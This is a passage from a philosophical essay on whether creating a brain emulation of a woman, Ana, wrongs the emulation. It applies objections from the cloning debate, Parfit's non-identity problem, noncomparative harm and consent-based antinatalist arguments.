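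The President's Council on Bioethics identified "a special problem of consent" in cloning a child. Nobody consents to being born, but the Council argued that a clone's lack of consent matters when the risks are exceptional, and that the cloners, who cannot ask the child, must then give a compelling reason for going ahead. In animal experiments up to 2002, more than 89% of transferred cloned embryos did not survive to birth, and many of the animals born alive were abnormal. The Council concluded that there was no ethical way to find out whether cloning could become safe for children, because any experiment to make it safe would use a child as its subject. Critics had made much the same objection to in vitro fertilisation, which later became routine, but the Council held that a good outcome does not show that the first attempts were ethical.

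This argument applies to emulation with little change. Success with mice would not show that the method was safe for people, partly because a mouse cannot report that its memories are wrong. In the IEET essay, Rothblatt proposes developing reasoning, feeling and memory separately, with no self present to suffer, and then connecting small parts of them for a short time. That might work for software that engineers assemble from modules. But an emulation reproduces a whole brain, in which these abilities are harder to separate, and even a brief run might create someone who lives only that long.

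The Council also objected that cloning means making children instead of begetting them. Parents who conceive a child do not choose its genes, and the Council thought this helps them treat the child as an equal and not as their product. A cloner chooses all the genes in advance. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas argued that people whose parents had chosen their genes could not regard themselves as the undivided authors of their lives. Mameli replies that parents also deliberately shape their children's characters through upbringing, and that many effects of upbringing are irreversible while some genetic effects can be reversed.

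Self-emulation fixes far more than genes, but that alone does not make the objection stronger. Ana formed most of her habits and values while living her own life, without thinking of the emulation, which receives them much as a child receives a native language. The objection is stronger when a maker edits the recording first, for instance by removing Ana's fondness for long holidays so that the emulation will work through the summer.

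Other critics of cloning appealed to a child's right to an open future, an idea from the philosopher Joel Feinberg. He discussed Amish parents in Wisconsin who wanted to take their children out of school at 14, two years early. Feinberg argued that taking them out four or six years early would have been illegitimate, because it would have left them unfit for anything except Amish life. The right requires parents to leave a child able to choose from a reasonable range of lives. Mameli answers that a clone would have roughly the same range as its original, so cloning someone with many options would give the child many. The required minimum also cannot be very high, since nobody thinks that poor parents violate the right by raising their own children.

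Ana's emulation starts with the options of a 45-year-old. Ana's earlier choices have closed off some careers, but plenty of options remain. The emulation's surroundings are a greater threat to its freedom. Mameli notes that people in a society that allows them only one career are not free to choose their lives, whatever their talents. An emulation that a company runs solely to prepare tax returns is in the same position. The right to an open future therefore counts much more against some uses of emulations than against making them.

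The objection to cloning that applies most closely to emulation is in Holm's *A Life in the Shadow* (1998). Critics feared that a cloned child would grow up in the shadow of someone with the same genes, whose talents, illnesses and perhaps cause of death were already known. Relatives would compare the two. People might regard the clone's achievements as second-hand if the two lives turned out alike, and would want to know why if they differed. The pressure might be worst for a child whose parents had cloned a dead son or daughter.

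Harris and Michael Tooley replied that identical twins have no trouble seeing themselves as separate people, and that a clone would be a delayed twin. The Council thought the delay mattered, because ordinary twins begin life together and neither has to measure up to a life that everyone already knows about. Mameli expects that clones would often rebel against the comparison, and that schools could teach them that genes do not fix a person's life. A monarch's eldest child also grows up with a nation's expectations, and nobody forbids monarchs to have children. There were no cloned people to ask, and the Council admitted that its concerns about identity were speculative.

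### What shared memories change

Several of these replies depend on how little a clone has in common with its original. A clone grows up in a different decade with different friends, so relatives who expect it to repeat the original's life have misunderstood genetics, and someone can correct them. Ana's emulation remembers the same decade and the same friends as Ana, so relatives who expect it to think and behave like her will mostly be right, at least at first, and explaining genetics to them won't change that expectation.

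McCarthy argues that a clone who knew a lot about its original could still decide how to live. It might carry on the original's work or avoid anything like it. But McCarthy assumes that the clone would know only the kinds of things people know about their parents or friends. Ana's emulation knows far more, including things she has never told anyone.

But the emulation's knowledge stops on the morning of the scan. The child clone of a 45-year-old could look up, at every age, what the original was doing at that age. The emulation has no such record of the years ahead, because Ana will be living them at the same time. In this respect emulations resemble ordinary twins more than clones do, and Holm's worry is weaker for them.

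This holds only if the clinic runs the model soon after the scan. If the clinic stores the recording for twenty years, Ana is 65 when the emulation wakes up, and it can read about the business she started and the divorce that followed. Since it has her character as well as her genes, it would have better reason than a clone to fear doing the same.

A destructive scan leaves no living Ana to compare the emulation with, but her family may want her back, as parents in the cloning debate might have wanted a dead child back. A cloned child could resent and refuse the role of replacing the dead, whereas the emulation may be eager to take it on because it remembers being the person the family misses. That eagerness makes the family's expectations easier to live with, but on the new-person view the emulation is still taking over a dead woman's life.

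If Ana is alive, her emulation will be shut out of a life that feels like its own because it shares her memories. The cloned child in Holm's argument has a different problem, which is the risk of being pushed into someone else's life. Rebelling against other people's hopes would not help the emulation, because it is the one hoping to go home. Defenders of cloning pointed out that many children cope well with complicated families, but the philosopher Onora O'Neill thought it very different for prospective parents to seek out confused relationships for a child from the start. Ana would be doing so knowingly, since she knows everyone her emulation will miss.

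## The non-identity problem applied to emulations

Suppose the clinic runs Ana's scan before its engineers have finished the simulated body. The emulation wakes with blurred vision and a constant ache that nobody knows how to remove. It still enjoys conversation and music, and on the whole it is glad to be alive. When it complains that the clinic should have waited, the clinic answers that the emulation would not have existed without that decision. If the new-person view is correct, this answer is hard to rebut. The case is an example of the non-identity problem, the difficulty of saying whom a choice wrongs when the supposed victim would never have existed without it.

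### Parfit's young mother

In *The Non-Identity Problem*, Parfit (1984) imagines a 14-year-old girl who decides to have a child. Because she is so young, she gives her son a bad start that affects him all his life, although his life is still worth living. If she had waited several years, she could have given a child a much better start. Most people who consider the case think she should have waited, and the natural explanation is that having him so early was bad for him.

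Parfit argues that the mother did not make her son worse off by having him when she did. A child conceived several years later would have grown from a different egg and sperm, and so would have been somebody else. Waiting would not have given this boy a better start, because he would never have existed. Since his life is worth living, it is not worse for him than never existing. Some people think that creating someone with a good life benefits them, and others deny it, but neither view implies that his mother made him worse off.

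This becomes a problem when combined with a principle many people find obvious, that a choice can be bad only if it is bad for someone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* calls this the person-affecting intuition. If nobody else suffers from the girl's choice, the principle implies that nothing is wrong with it. Anyone who still thinks she should have waited must either give up the principle or explain how her choice was bad for her son without making him worse off.

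Replying that waiting would have been better for "her child" doesn't solve the problem, because the phrase means whichever child she had, and no particular child would have been better off. Parfit compares this to praising a general for always making his the winning side, which is accurate but isn't evidence of military skill if he does it by changing sides whenever he is about to lose. Similarly, "Ana's emulation would have done better in ten years" can be true even if no particular emulation would have done better.

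### A poor but bearable life

A number can represent how well a whole life goes for whoever lives it, with only lives above zero worth living and those below zero not worth living. Nobody can measure lives this precisely, but the numbers make the comparisons easier to follow. The life of the emulation with the ache is rated 40.

If the clinic's only alternative was to run nothing, the emulation has not suffered comparative harm, meaning it is not worse off than it would otherwise have been. The clinic's answer would be much weaker at a welfare level of minus 20, since many philosophers think such a life is worse than none. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher David Heyd disagrees, holding that nobody can compare a person's welfare with their never existing, so even a wretched life is not worse for them than no life. He concludes that creating such a person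 is neither wrong nor permissible, because ordinary moral categories do not apply. A clinic could then create someone in unrelieved agony without wronging them, which is a strong reason to doubt Heyd's position.

The clinic's answer also covers only defects that the emulation could not have existed without. If the engineers had a working remedy for the ache and forgot to switch it on, the same emulation could have had a better life. It makes no difference that the emulation did not yet exist when they forgot. In one of Parfit's examples, someone leaves broken glass in a wood and it wounds a child a hundred years later. The child would have existed anyway and walked through the wood unhurt, so this is ordinary harm. Bostrom similarly holds that a being that will exist tomorrow already matters morally when someone sets up a mechanism today that will hurt it. Once the emulation is running, it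 can also complain if the clinic needlessly delays a repair.

### Waiting ten years

Now suppose the engineers expect to have a sound simulated body in ten years. The clinic could wait in two ways.

| | If the clinic runs a scan now | If the clinic waits ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Case A | The scan of Ana at 45, with the fault: 40 | The same scan, without the fault: 70 |
| Case B | The scan of Ana at 45, with the fault: 40 | A new scan of Ana at 55, without the fault: 70 |

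In case A, the same being seems to get a life at 40 when it could have had one at 70. Running the scan now makes its life worse by 30, which is a comparative harm. In case B, waiting would produce an emulation from a different recording, with ten more years of memories. That emulation seems to be a different being, much as a child conceived later would be. Nobody is made worse off by 30, because the emulation with the life at 40 could never have had the life at 70.

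Parfit compares two medical testing programmes. Some pregnant women have a condition that will disable the child they are carrying unless they receive treatment. Other women have a condition that would cause the same disability in any child they conceived now, but it goes away within two months. The government can afford to test for only one condition, and either programme would result in 1,000 fewer disabled children a year. Testing during pregnancy would allow doctors to cure children already conceived, while testing before conception would lead women to wait and have different children. Parfit thinks the two programmes are equally worthwhile. By the same reasoning, running the scan now would be equally objectionable in cases A and B. Someone who recognises only comparative harm would object only in case A, so their objection depends heavily on whether case A involves a single being.

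There is reason to doubt that coming from a particular file is enough to make an emulation the particular being it is. As in the branching problem, two runs of one file produce two beings. Parfit notes the same limit in the human case, where identical twins grow from one pair of cells, so their origin cannot distinguish one from the other.

Suppose the clinic runs the file today with the fault and again in ten years without it. There are then two emulations, one with a life at 40 and the other with a life at 70. Cancelling today's run doesn't seem to change who wakes up in ten years. If it doesn't, the later emulation is someone other than the one the clinic could have run today, and nobody loses 30 in case A either. To avoid this result, one would have to say that an emulation's identity depends on whether another run takes place, an awkward feature that some theories of identity already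 have.

A frozen human embryo suggests the opposite answer. If a fertility clinic transfers a stored embryo ten years late, most people would probably say the same child has been born later. But the embryo grows into the child, whereas the file stays on the disk after every run and can be used again. Even for humans, Velleman, in *Persons in Prospect*, calls it controversial whether the same egg and sperm would always produce the same person. He adds that even if two policies led to exactly the same people, neither policy could harm or benefit them.

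Wolf would resist the argument. In *Do Future Persons Presently Have Alternate Possible Identities?*, he holds that the criteria for who someone would have been are too vague to support such fine distinctions, and that the same child could have been born either healthy or with a genetic impairment. On a view like this, Ana's emulation might be a single possible being even in case B. That is more plausible for two scans of one woman than for two children of one couple, but someone who accepts it must still explain which of two simultaneous runs would have been that being.

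If each run creates a different being, a careless clinic may be able to escape a complaint of comparative harm by moving the run to another day. Melinda Roberts has proposed a reply that helps in many human cases. Before conception, parents cannot know which egg and sperm will meet, so any particular child's chance of existing is tiny whatever they choose. If that child does come to exist, it will be better off under the better choice, so the worse choice lowers its expected welfare. A clinic can know exactly which file it will run, on which computer and when. Its decision can make one being almost certain to exist and rule out another, so Roberts's reply helps less with emulations than with children.

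On the same-person view, the problem does not arise, because the emulation is Ana, who already exists and is choosing between two continuations of her own life. She is like a patient who can have a clumsy artificial hand now or a good one in ten years. Running the scan now gives her a life at 40 when she could have had one at 70. If she is dying, waiting might mean losing her only chance of survival, but she would still be comparing two possible futures of her own.

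The clinic therefore cannot claim both that the emulation consented and that it would otherwise never have existed. If the emulation is Ana, her signature may count as its consent, but she already existed. If the emulation is someone new, it may owe its existence to the clinic's decision, but it did not sign anything.

### Comparing possible lives

Parfit responds by giving up the requirement that a bad choice must have a victim. Under his principle Q, if the same number of people would live in either of two outcomes, the outcome in which people have worse lives is worse, even if they are different people. In cases A and B there is one emulation either way, and 40 is less than 70, so it is worse to run the scan now, whether the possible emulations are one being or two.

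The disadvantage of Q is that it gives the emulation with the ache no complaint of its own. The objection to creating it is that the clinic could have created a better life, perhaps someone else's. Q also implies that it would have been better if someone else had existed in the emulation's place. Parfit accepts the equivalent claim about the 14-year-old's son, but denies that this makes the son's existence bad or that his mother ought to regret having him. An emulation may find little comfort in those denials, but that does not make Q's claim about it false.

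Q does not apply when the outcomes contain different numbers of lives, and a clinic with one good recording can easily vary how many emulations it runs. Suppose it can run one emulation at a welfare level of 70 or five at 40. Adding up welfare favours the five, with a total of 200, but it also favours a hundred emulations at 1 over one at 70. Philosophers call an extreme version of this result the repugnant conclusion. Averaging welfare avoids it, but would count against creating an emulation at 70 in a world where everyone else was at 80.

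Another proposal is that a life adds value only if it is above some critical level of welfare. If that level is 50, seven emulations at 40 count as minus 70, while one at minus 10 counts as minus 60. It would then be better to create the one emulation whose life is not worth living. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes attempts to combine these principles with other values, such as fairness, but notes that their supporters have not worked out how to balance the values.

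Bostrom's principle about choosing the being with the best prospects applies directly to makers. It becomes a firm requirement if the candidates would have the same effects on the maker and everyone else. The clinic therefore has a reason to wait in both cases, but the principle doesn't specify how much weight that reason should have. If waiting would bankrupt the clinic, for instance, the clinic must decide for itself whether a gain of 30 justifies bankruptcy.

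The principle could also recommend making somebody else. Suppose the clinic has a scan of Ben, who is more cheerful than Ana and whose emulation would have a life at 85. The principle then gives the clinic a reason to run Ben's scan, although Ana came in for an emulation of herself. Few people think their own parents did wrong by not finding partners with whom they would have had happier children. The clinic might instead edit Ana's recording to make her emulation more cheerful, but the earlier objection to designing people would then apply.

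### Harm without being worse off

The emulation's own complaint is easier to explain if harm does not require a comparison with what would otherwise have happened. Noncomparative harm means being put in a state that is bad in itself. Singh, in *The Hypothetical Consent Objection to Anti-Natalism*, summarises an account of this kind by the philosopher Seana Shiffrin, whose examples of harms include broken limbs, disabilities, pain, significant losses and death. On this account, a rescuer who has to break a drowning woman's arm to save her both harms and benefits her. A supporter of comparative harm might say that the rescuer does not harm her, because she would otherwise have drowned.

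Shiffrin thinks harms separate a person's life from their will, so that the person endures what happens to them instead of directing it. The emulation's ache fits this account. Its longing for Ana's home may fit too, since from its first day the emulation has to live a life very different from the one it wants.

Harman (2004), in *Can We Harm and Benefit in Creating?*, uses noncomparative harm to answer the non-identity problem. In her view, an action harms someone if it causes them pain, early death, bodily damage or deformity, even if they would not have existed without it. Whether the harm is wrong depends on whether there are good enough reasons for causing it. A surgeon who removes an appendix harms the patient by cutting them open, but the operation is justified because it prevents something worse.

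Harman's main example is a lax policy on radioactive waste that makes life slightly more convenient. The policy changes who will be born, and some of those people will have deformities or die young from cancer. They will also enjoy the good things in their lives, but other people would have enjoyed similar good things under a stricter policy. The benefits of being alive therefore roughly cancel out, and only the slight convenience is left to weigh against the serious harm.

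The same reasoning applies to both of Ana's cases. If the clinic runs the scan now, an emulation gets the pleasures of life together with the ache. If it waits, an emulation gets similar pleasures without the ache. The pleasures roughly cancel out, leaving years of pain to weigh against the convenience of having an emulation sooner. Unless the clinic has a much better reason for hurrying, it acts wrongly because of what happens to the emulation it creates.

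The clinic might reply that the emulation is glad to exist. Harman answers a similar objection with the example of a man whose imprisonment in a Nazi concentration camp deepened his understanding so much that his life was better overall. He does not wish that it had never happened, but the Nazis still wronged him. A person can therefore be glad of the result and still have a complaint. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the Nazis imprisoned an existing man against his will. Harman agrees that the man's lack of consent matters, but argues that what he suffered matters too.

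The clinic has a stronger defence if waiting would not help. Harman compares Tammy, whose child will be deaf unless she waits two months to conceive, with Patty, whose child will be deaf whenever she conceives. Harman counts deafness as a harm. Patty has more reason than Tammy to go ahead, because she can avoid the harm only by not conceiving at all. The clinic would be in Patty's position if its engineers discovered that every emulation will have the ache, whenever it is made. In *Harming as Causing Harm*, Harman describes choices about whether to create anyone at all as the hard cases, because there is no other new person whose benefits could balance those of the person created.

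In the 2004 paper, Harman allows such creation if creating nobody would be tragic enough to justify the harm, or if the harm is fairly minor and unavoidable for anyone the creator could create. For a healthy woman like Ana, going without an emulation would probably be disappointing but not tragic. A severe, permanent ache would therefore count heavily against her plan, perhaps more heavily than a comparable condition would count against having a child for a couple who had no other way to raise one.

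Harman proposes to measure harm partly against the normal healthy state of the person's species. An emulation has no natural body, so its healthy state is unclear. If the standard is Ana's own body, an emulation without a sense of smell has been harmed. If the standard is the best body that engineers can build, the same emulation might count as healthy today and disabled in ten years. Shiffrin's account avoids this problem because it depends on what the emulation has to endure, but it is less clear what the account implies about an emulation that does not mind being unable to smell.

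Other philosophers set a threshold that the life as a whole must meet. Bonnie Steinbock argues that creating a child can wrong it if its life will fall below a decent minimum, which includes being able to feel pleasure, learn and have relationships. The life of an emulation that spent all its time alone might fall below that minimum even if it were worth living.

A broader worry is that every life contains pain, so creating anyone causes noncomparative harm. Harman accepts this, but thinks the good things in the child's life ordinarily outweigh the harm. Shiffrin is less willing to let benefits justify harm, which leads to an argument about consent that applies to all procreation.

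### Rights and a life worth living

An emulation may have a serious complaint even if it is not in pain. In an example from the philosopher Gregory Kavka, a rich man pays a couple $50,000 to have a child and hand it over at birth as his slave. The child's life is worth living, and without the contract the couple would almost certainly have had a different child or none. Suppose a company runs Ana's scan only because it will own the emulation and pay it nothing. The work is pleasant and the emulation's life is at 60. The obvious objection is that everyone has a right not to be a slave, even if the life is pleasant.

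Someone can violate a right without making its holder worse off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from James Woodward, in which an airline refuses to sell a man a ticket because of his race and the plane then crashes, killing everyone aboard. The refusal saved his life, but it was still wrong. Archard (2004), in *Wrongful Life*, applies this approach to creation, arguing that people violate a child's right if they knowingly and avoidably bring the child into a situation where the child cannot enjoy it.

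Parfit objects that people can waive their rights. He describes a man, born to a 14-year-old mother, who wrote angrily to *The Times* after a politician welcomed a fall in teenage pregnancies. The man's early years had been hard, but he was glad to be alive. If someone said his mother had violated his right to a good start, he could reply that he waived it. An emulation that liked its job could say the same about its right to be free.

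According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Velleman denies that being glad to exist amounts to waiving one's rights. His position is especially plausible for emulations, because a company could choose volunteers who enjoy taking orders, or edit their recordings until the emulations enjoyed it. An emulation's contentment might then be part of what the company had done to it. Parfit himself grants that creators cannot assume everyone will waive their rights.

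The appeal to rights can also condemn too much. Suppose a couple are slaves who cannot escape, and any child they have will be a slave too. The child will lack the same right as the child in Kavka's example, but it is much less clear that this couple do wrong. One response is that the couple in Kavka's example do wrong by exploiting their child, since they profit unfairly from the contract, while the enslaved couple do not exploit theirs. On this view, a company that makes an emulation to get unpaid work differs from Ana, who might make one in a country that treats emulations as property but intend to let it live freely. It would still be safer for Ana to wait until the law protected the emulation, since her intentions would not bind anyone who inherited it.

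### Accepting the conclusion

The philosopher David Boonin accepts that the choices in typical non-identity cases are not wrong. On this view, the clinic may run the scan now if the emulation's life is worth living, the emulation could not have existed without the fault, and nobody else is worse off. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Heyd sometimes suggests a more permissive view, that creators cannot wrong someone if they control whether that person exists. A clinic that could have given the same emulation a sound body today would then be free to withhold it. Boonin's defence covers only flaws that the emulation could not have existed without.

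Boonin suggests that people find his conclusion hard to believe because a poor life usually means that someone is worse off than they could have been. He thinks people judge non-identity cases, which are unusual, as if they were ordinary ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that philosophers who have the difference clearly in mind still object to the choices made in non-identity cases.

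The conclusion is harder to accept for emulations than for children. Parents rarely time conception to avoid blame for their child's circumstances, but a company could plan its whole business for this purpose, ensuring that better conditions would always have gone to a different emulation. On Boonin's view, none of the company's emulations would have a complaint about being created, as long as each life was at least barely worth living.

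### Running the same life again

The comparisons so far have assumed that each emulation's life counts separately. In *Replication Ethics*, Kent (2019) asks whether this should hold when the lives are exactly alike. He imagines a group of terminally ill 21-year-olds whose brains are still intact. Scientists have just enough time to scan them before they die. The scientists could then run the life of one patient, Alice, many times, or run the lives of the same number of different patients once each.

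Every run takes place on an isolated computer with a rich simulated world. Alice's runs all receive the same inputs, including the same random numbers, so they match exactly. Nobody watches the runs, and no emulation knows about the others. Kent assumes that all the emulations are conscious and have good lives. The only reason for running them is the value of those lives.

If each life is worth 70 and values add up, five runs of Alice are worth 350. That is as good as five different people at 70 and better than five at 60, and it is cheaper because Alice needs only one scan. Kent describes two objections. The stronger is replication futility, the view that repeating Alice's life adds nothing, so five runs are worth only 70. The weaker is replication inferiority, the view that the repeats are worth less than the lives of different people.

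The usual explanation for diminishing value does not apply to repeated runs of Alice. People care less about an eleventh orange because they have already had ten, but Alice does not remember her earlier runs, so she cannot tire of them. Kent still finds it hard to believe that a billion identical Alices would be as good as a billion different people. Fairness may be part of the reason, since running only Alice gives all the lives to her and leaves the others with none.

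Kent's question also affects how to count emulations. If consciousness depends only on how a system processes information, perfect duplicates might share a single set of experiences, and two identical runs might then amount to one life. We would have to settle this before applying Principle Q, because we would need to know whether two outcomes contained the same number of people. Counting duplicates as one life would not restore the first reading of case A, though, because one run has an ache and the other does not, so they are not perfect duplicates.

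The question also applies to near-duplicates. Kent points out that if an exact repeat adds no value, a repeat in which one patch of colour briefly looks different can hardly add much. It is then difficult to say how different two lives must be before both count fully. Kent warns against applying this idea to existing people, because claiming that members of a group are too alike to matter separately could dehumanise them.

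Kent considers only good lives, but replication futility looks much worse when applied to suffering. Suppose the clinic tests its simulated nerves by running the same painful minute a thousand times with identical inputs. Replication futility implies that the last 999 runs do no further harm. If it is wrong, the clinic has caused a thousand minutes of pain. The clinic could avoid that risk by recording the first run, since the others would produce the same results.

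## The argument that nobody can consent to being created

Suppose the clinic does everything well. The simulated body works, the emulation has friends and money, and its life is at 70 on the earlier scale. It will still miss the home it remembers, lose people it loves and one day stop running, and on the new-person view it never agreed to any of this. Some philosophers think that is enough to make creating it wrong, even if the clinic could not have given anyone a better life. They would object to having children for the same reason:

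1. It is wrong to impose serious harm on someone without their consent, unless doing so spares them a greater harm.
2. Creating a person imposes serious harm on them.
3. Creating a person does not spare them a greater harm.
4. Nobody can consent to being created.
5. Creating a person is therefore wrong.

The argument comes from Shiffrin's work on noncomparative harm, so its supporters do not have to show that the emulation would have been better off never existing or that its life is bad on the whole.

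### Gold dropped on an island

Singh retells Shiffrin's main example in *The Hypothetical Consent Objection to Anti-Natalism*. A rich man called Wealthy wants to share his fortune with the people of a nearby island, who don't need more money. He can reach them only by air, so he drops a hundred cubes of gold from his plane, taking care not to hit anyone. Most islanders are surprised and happy, but one cube breaks the arm of a man called Unlucky. Unlucky may be better off overall, since he can keep the gold. Shiffrin still thinks Wealthy had no right to put him at risk.

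The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anti-Natalism* compares this case with a rescue much like that of the drowning woman. A man is trapped in a car that is about to explode, and a passer-by can free him only by breaking his arm, with no time to ask for consent. The passer-by may do so because it saves the man from death. Wealthy causes the same injury, but Unlucky gets only what Shiffrin calls a pure benefit, a good that does not remove or prevent any harm.

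Shiffrin's other examples of pure benefits include exceptional memory, encyclopaedic knowledge and twenty extra IQ points. She holds that nobody may break an unconsenting person's arm to give them any of these. A clinic might well advertise such improvements, since memory should be easier to extend in software than in a brain, but in her view they could not justify the pain in an emulation's life.

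Singh turns these cases into a principle. One may knowingly do non-trivial harm to an unconsenting person if and only if one reasonably expects to save that person from some other harm, and the harm one imposes is the lesser of the two. On this principle, a surgeon may do 20 units of harm to prevent 50, but not to provide a benefit of 500. Pure benefits do not count, so Wealthy could not justify his act by dropping larger cubes.

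Parents cannot meet the first condition, since before conception there is nobody to save. The principle therefore seems to rule out all procreation, but Shiffrin does not draw that conclusion. She calls unconsented burdens "morally problematic but not always impermissible", and thinks parents may have children if they commit to sharing or relieving the burdens their children will bear. Singh doubts that anything parents do later can make the original act permissible, but does not endorse full antinatalism either, and suggests that an ethics based on dignity instead of welfare might be more favorable to procreation.

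Magnusson (2026), in *On the Consent-Based Argument for Anti-Natalism*, defends the argument against its recent critics. Some reject the principle about harm. Others think that parents may act paternalistically for a child, that they can infer the child would consent, or that they can compensate the child or keep the harm small. Magnusson finds all these replies weaker than they first appear and concludes that the argument remains a serious challenge to procreation, which is a more modest claim than that procreation is wrong.

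### How much harm an emulation would suffer

The philosopher David DeGrazia objects that parents often impose hardship on their children for a pure benefit, such as excellence in music or athletics, and that nobody thinks this wrong. Singh would answer that the amount of harm matters. In one of Singh's examples, a tour leader on a train sees a magnificent sunset while all the passengers are asleep. He wakes them in time to see it by sending a mild electric current through their seats and bunks. The passengers would be ungrateful to complain, even though the shock prevented no harm. But if the current had risked burning or scarring them, the tour leader could not have assumed that they would accept it. Pure benefits can therefore justify trivial harms, so the consent argument depends on the harms of existence being serious.

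For human beings, Singh's list of those harms begins at birth, with distressing sensations, infection and complete dependence on other people. An emulation would avoid much of this, because it has no infancy and catches no diseases unless someone simulates them. The philosopher Christopher Belshaw thinks people exploit babies in order to produce adults, because a baby's life is full of pain the baby cannot understand. His argument does not apply to emulations. Making Ana's requires no new baby, and her own infancy ended decades before the clinic made its offer.

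Singh adds that being born is different from waking on the train, because the passengers are continuing a journey while a newborn has no earlier experience. On the new-person view, the emulation has no earlier experience of its own either, but it feels as if it is continuing Ana's life. It has her ways of coping with bad news, which should make its first months easier than a baby's. But it also has her expectations, and several of them will soon be disappointed.

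The makers of an emulation can partly decide how much it is able to suffer. Singh thinks that even many antinatalists would permit procreation if the harms of a typical life were trivial, and some supporters of the consent argument have refined it so that it would no longer apply if the good in an average life vastly outweighed the bad. Parents can do little to meet either condition, but a clinic could limit the intensity of an emulation's pain or prevent headaches altogether. However, the more closely the clinic reproduces Ana, the more of her vulnerability it reproduces. A being that could not grieve, for example, would be a poor emulation of her. Each change made to reduce suffering would also be another thing the clinic had done to the emulation without its consent.

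DeGrazia also suggests that parents usually expose their children to harm without imposing it. A mother who has a son knows he may break a leg, but she does not break it. This defence is less useful to a clinic, which decides what the emulation's surroundings contain. If the emulation has a headache because an engineer chose to leave headaches in, the engineer has come closer to imposing it. Singh thinks the lack of consent is a problem in either case.

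Some antinatalists object to the risk of serious harm, so their argument applies even to an emulation that might turn out to avoid it. David Benatar, the best-known defender of antinatalism, compares having a child to Russian roulette with the gun aimed at the child. Magnusson (2022), in *On Risk-Based Arguments for Anti-natalism*, takes the comparison to rest on a principle against imposing a high probability of catastrophic harm without consent. Catastrophic harm is harm bad enough to make one doubt whether the victim's life is worthwhile. Magnusson answers that most parents can estimate this risk from how people around them live, and that it is usually far lower than the one-in-six chance of being shot in Russian roulette.

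Matti Häyry, another antinatalist, thinks nobody should take the gamble, whatever the odds. He argues that not having a child has a value of zero for the potential child, that having one could turn out worse than zero, and that it is rational to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Magnusson objects that this rule would also forbid driving cars and flying planes. The rule suits people who have no idea how likely each outcome is, but parents usually have some idea.

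The makers of the first emulations would have almost no evidence about how emulated lives turn out, so they could not say whether the chance of a ruined life was one in six or one in six million. Häyry's caution is therefore much more reasonable for them than for parents. It would become less reasonable as successful emulations accumulated, but somebody would have to take the early risks to produce that evidence.

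Magnusson thinks a different principle about risk is the most promising. It forbids imposing even a remote risk of catastrophe on someone without consent, unless this is necessary for that person's essential interests, such as staying alive and avoiding extreme pain. For example, it seems wrong to press a button that has a one-in-ten-billion chance of giving a stranger a major electric shock if nobody has any good reason to press it. Magnusson and Shiffrin are both concerned here with what people impose without consent, so valid consent would answer both arguments. But unlike in Shiffrin's argument, the clinic's decision can be wrong under an argument from risk even if the emulation goes on to live happily for centuries.

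### When the client is dying

Suppose Ana has only weeks to live and asks for a destructive scan. On the same-person view, the clinic is rescuing her. Without the emulation she would lose the rest of her life, and the distress of waking in software is presumably a smaller harm, so both of Singh's conditions hold. The clinic does not strictly need them, because Ana has agreed, but they would matter if she were unconscious and her brain were failing. The clinic could then claim to be acting like the passer-by at the burning car.

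Singh's principle requires the harm to save the person who suffers it. On the new-person view, running the emulation saves nobody, because Ana dies whatever the clinic does and the emulation didn't exist before the first run, so it was never in danger. Ana may die more peacefully if she knows that someone with her memories will finish her book and comfort her husband, but that benefits Ana, not the emulation. Under the test Magnusson uses for essential interests, an act is necessary to someone's interests only if they would certainly be worse off without it. This test gives the same result, because no emulation is worse off if the clinic leaves the recording on the disk.

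| Ana's situation | Same-person view | New-person view |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy, and she signs | Running the model spares her nothing, but she agreed to it | It spares the emulation nothing, and the emulation did not agree |
| Dying, and she signs | It saves her from death, and she agreed to it | It spares the emulation nothing, and the emulation did not agree |
| Dying and unconscious, and nobody can ask her | It saves her from death, so Singh's principle may permit it without consent | It spares the emulation nothing, and neither Ana nor the emulation agreed |

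The clinic cannot be sure which view is correct, and it might argue that a 40% chance of saving Ana is better than none. Surgeons do operate at such odds. But a failed operation harms the patient who needed it. If the same-person view is false, Ana gains nothing, and a new person who was never ill bears the burdens.

A follower of Parfit might try to avoid the question of identity by arguing that the emulation preserves what mattered to Ana about staying alive, whether or not it is her. But to satisfy Singh's principle, they would have to show that Ana's death would have harmed the emulation too, and it is hard to see how it could have if the clinic had never run the recording.

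### A yes that someone else gave

Unlike a baby, the emulation remembers giving permission, though on the new-person view the permission was Ana's. A variation on Shiffrin's example shows why this memory is not enough. Suppose Wealthy first asks one islander, who says she would gladly risk a broken arm for a gold cube. He then drops a cube near her sister, who has exactly the same tastes and would have given the same answer. Wealthy has excellent evidence of what the sister would have said, but he has not asked her. Giving her a memory of the conversation would make the gold less surprising, but it would not mean that she had given permission.

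Ana's agreement may still reduce the harm. On Shiffrin's account, harm opens a gap between a person's life and their will, and willingly choosing to suffer can partly or even entirely close it. A marathon runner endures pain that would be appalling if someone else forced it on them. If the emulation remembers choosing this life, for reasons it still accepts, its hardships may be more like the runner's. Ana's agreement would then weaken the claim that creating the emulation seriously harms it, although the emulation itself would still not have consented.

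How much Ana's consent helps depends on what she imagined when she signed. If she spent the week picturing herself going home while someone else got used to life in software, the emulation will remember picturing that too, and then find that it is the one in software. Its life will be very different from the one it wanted, even though it clearly remembers saying yes.

Being glad later to have been created does not make up for the lack of consent either. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Gerald Harrison compares creating someone to placing a large bet in their name without asking them. They may be delighted with the money if the bet wins, but placing it was still wrong.

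### If the emulation can end its own run

Singh counts the harms of life as serious partly because nobody can escape them "without great cost", since the only way out is death. An emulation might have a control that let it stop its run at once, without pain, whenever it liked. Its complaint that it never agreed to be created would then seem weaker, just as someone whose friends drag them to a party has less to complain about if they are free to go home.

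But an emulation that stops its run has no other life to return to. A painless stop spares it the suffering that often comes with dying, but death itself may still be bad. *Better Never to Have Been, Better to Cease to Be?* (Leak, 2026) examines two accounts of why death is bad, which Benatar uses to deny that antinatalism implies that people would be better off dead. The first is that death deprives people of the good things in life, and the second is that it annihilates them. Stopping the run would do both to the emulation. If its life is at 70, it would lose a great deal. If it is in constant pain with no prospect of relief, it has little good left to lose, but on the second account its annihilation is still bad for it. Only someone who agreed with Epicurus that death is not bad for the person who dies could say that a painless exit does the emulation no harm.

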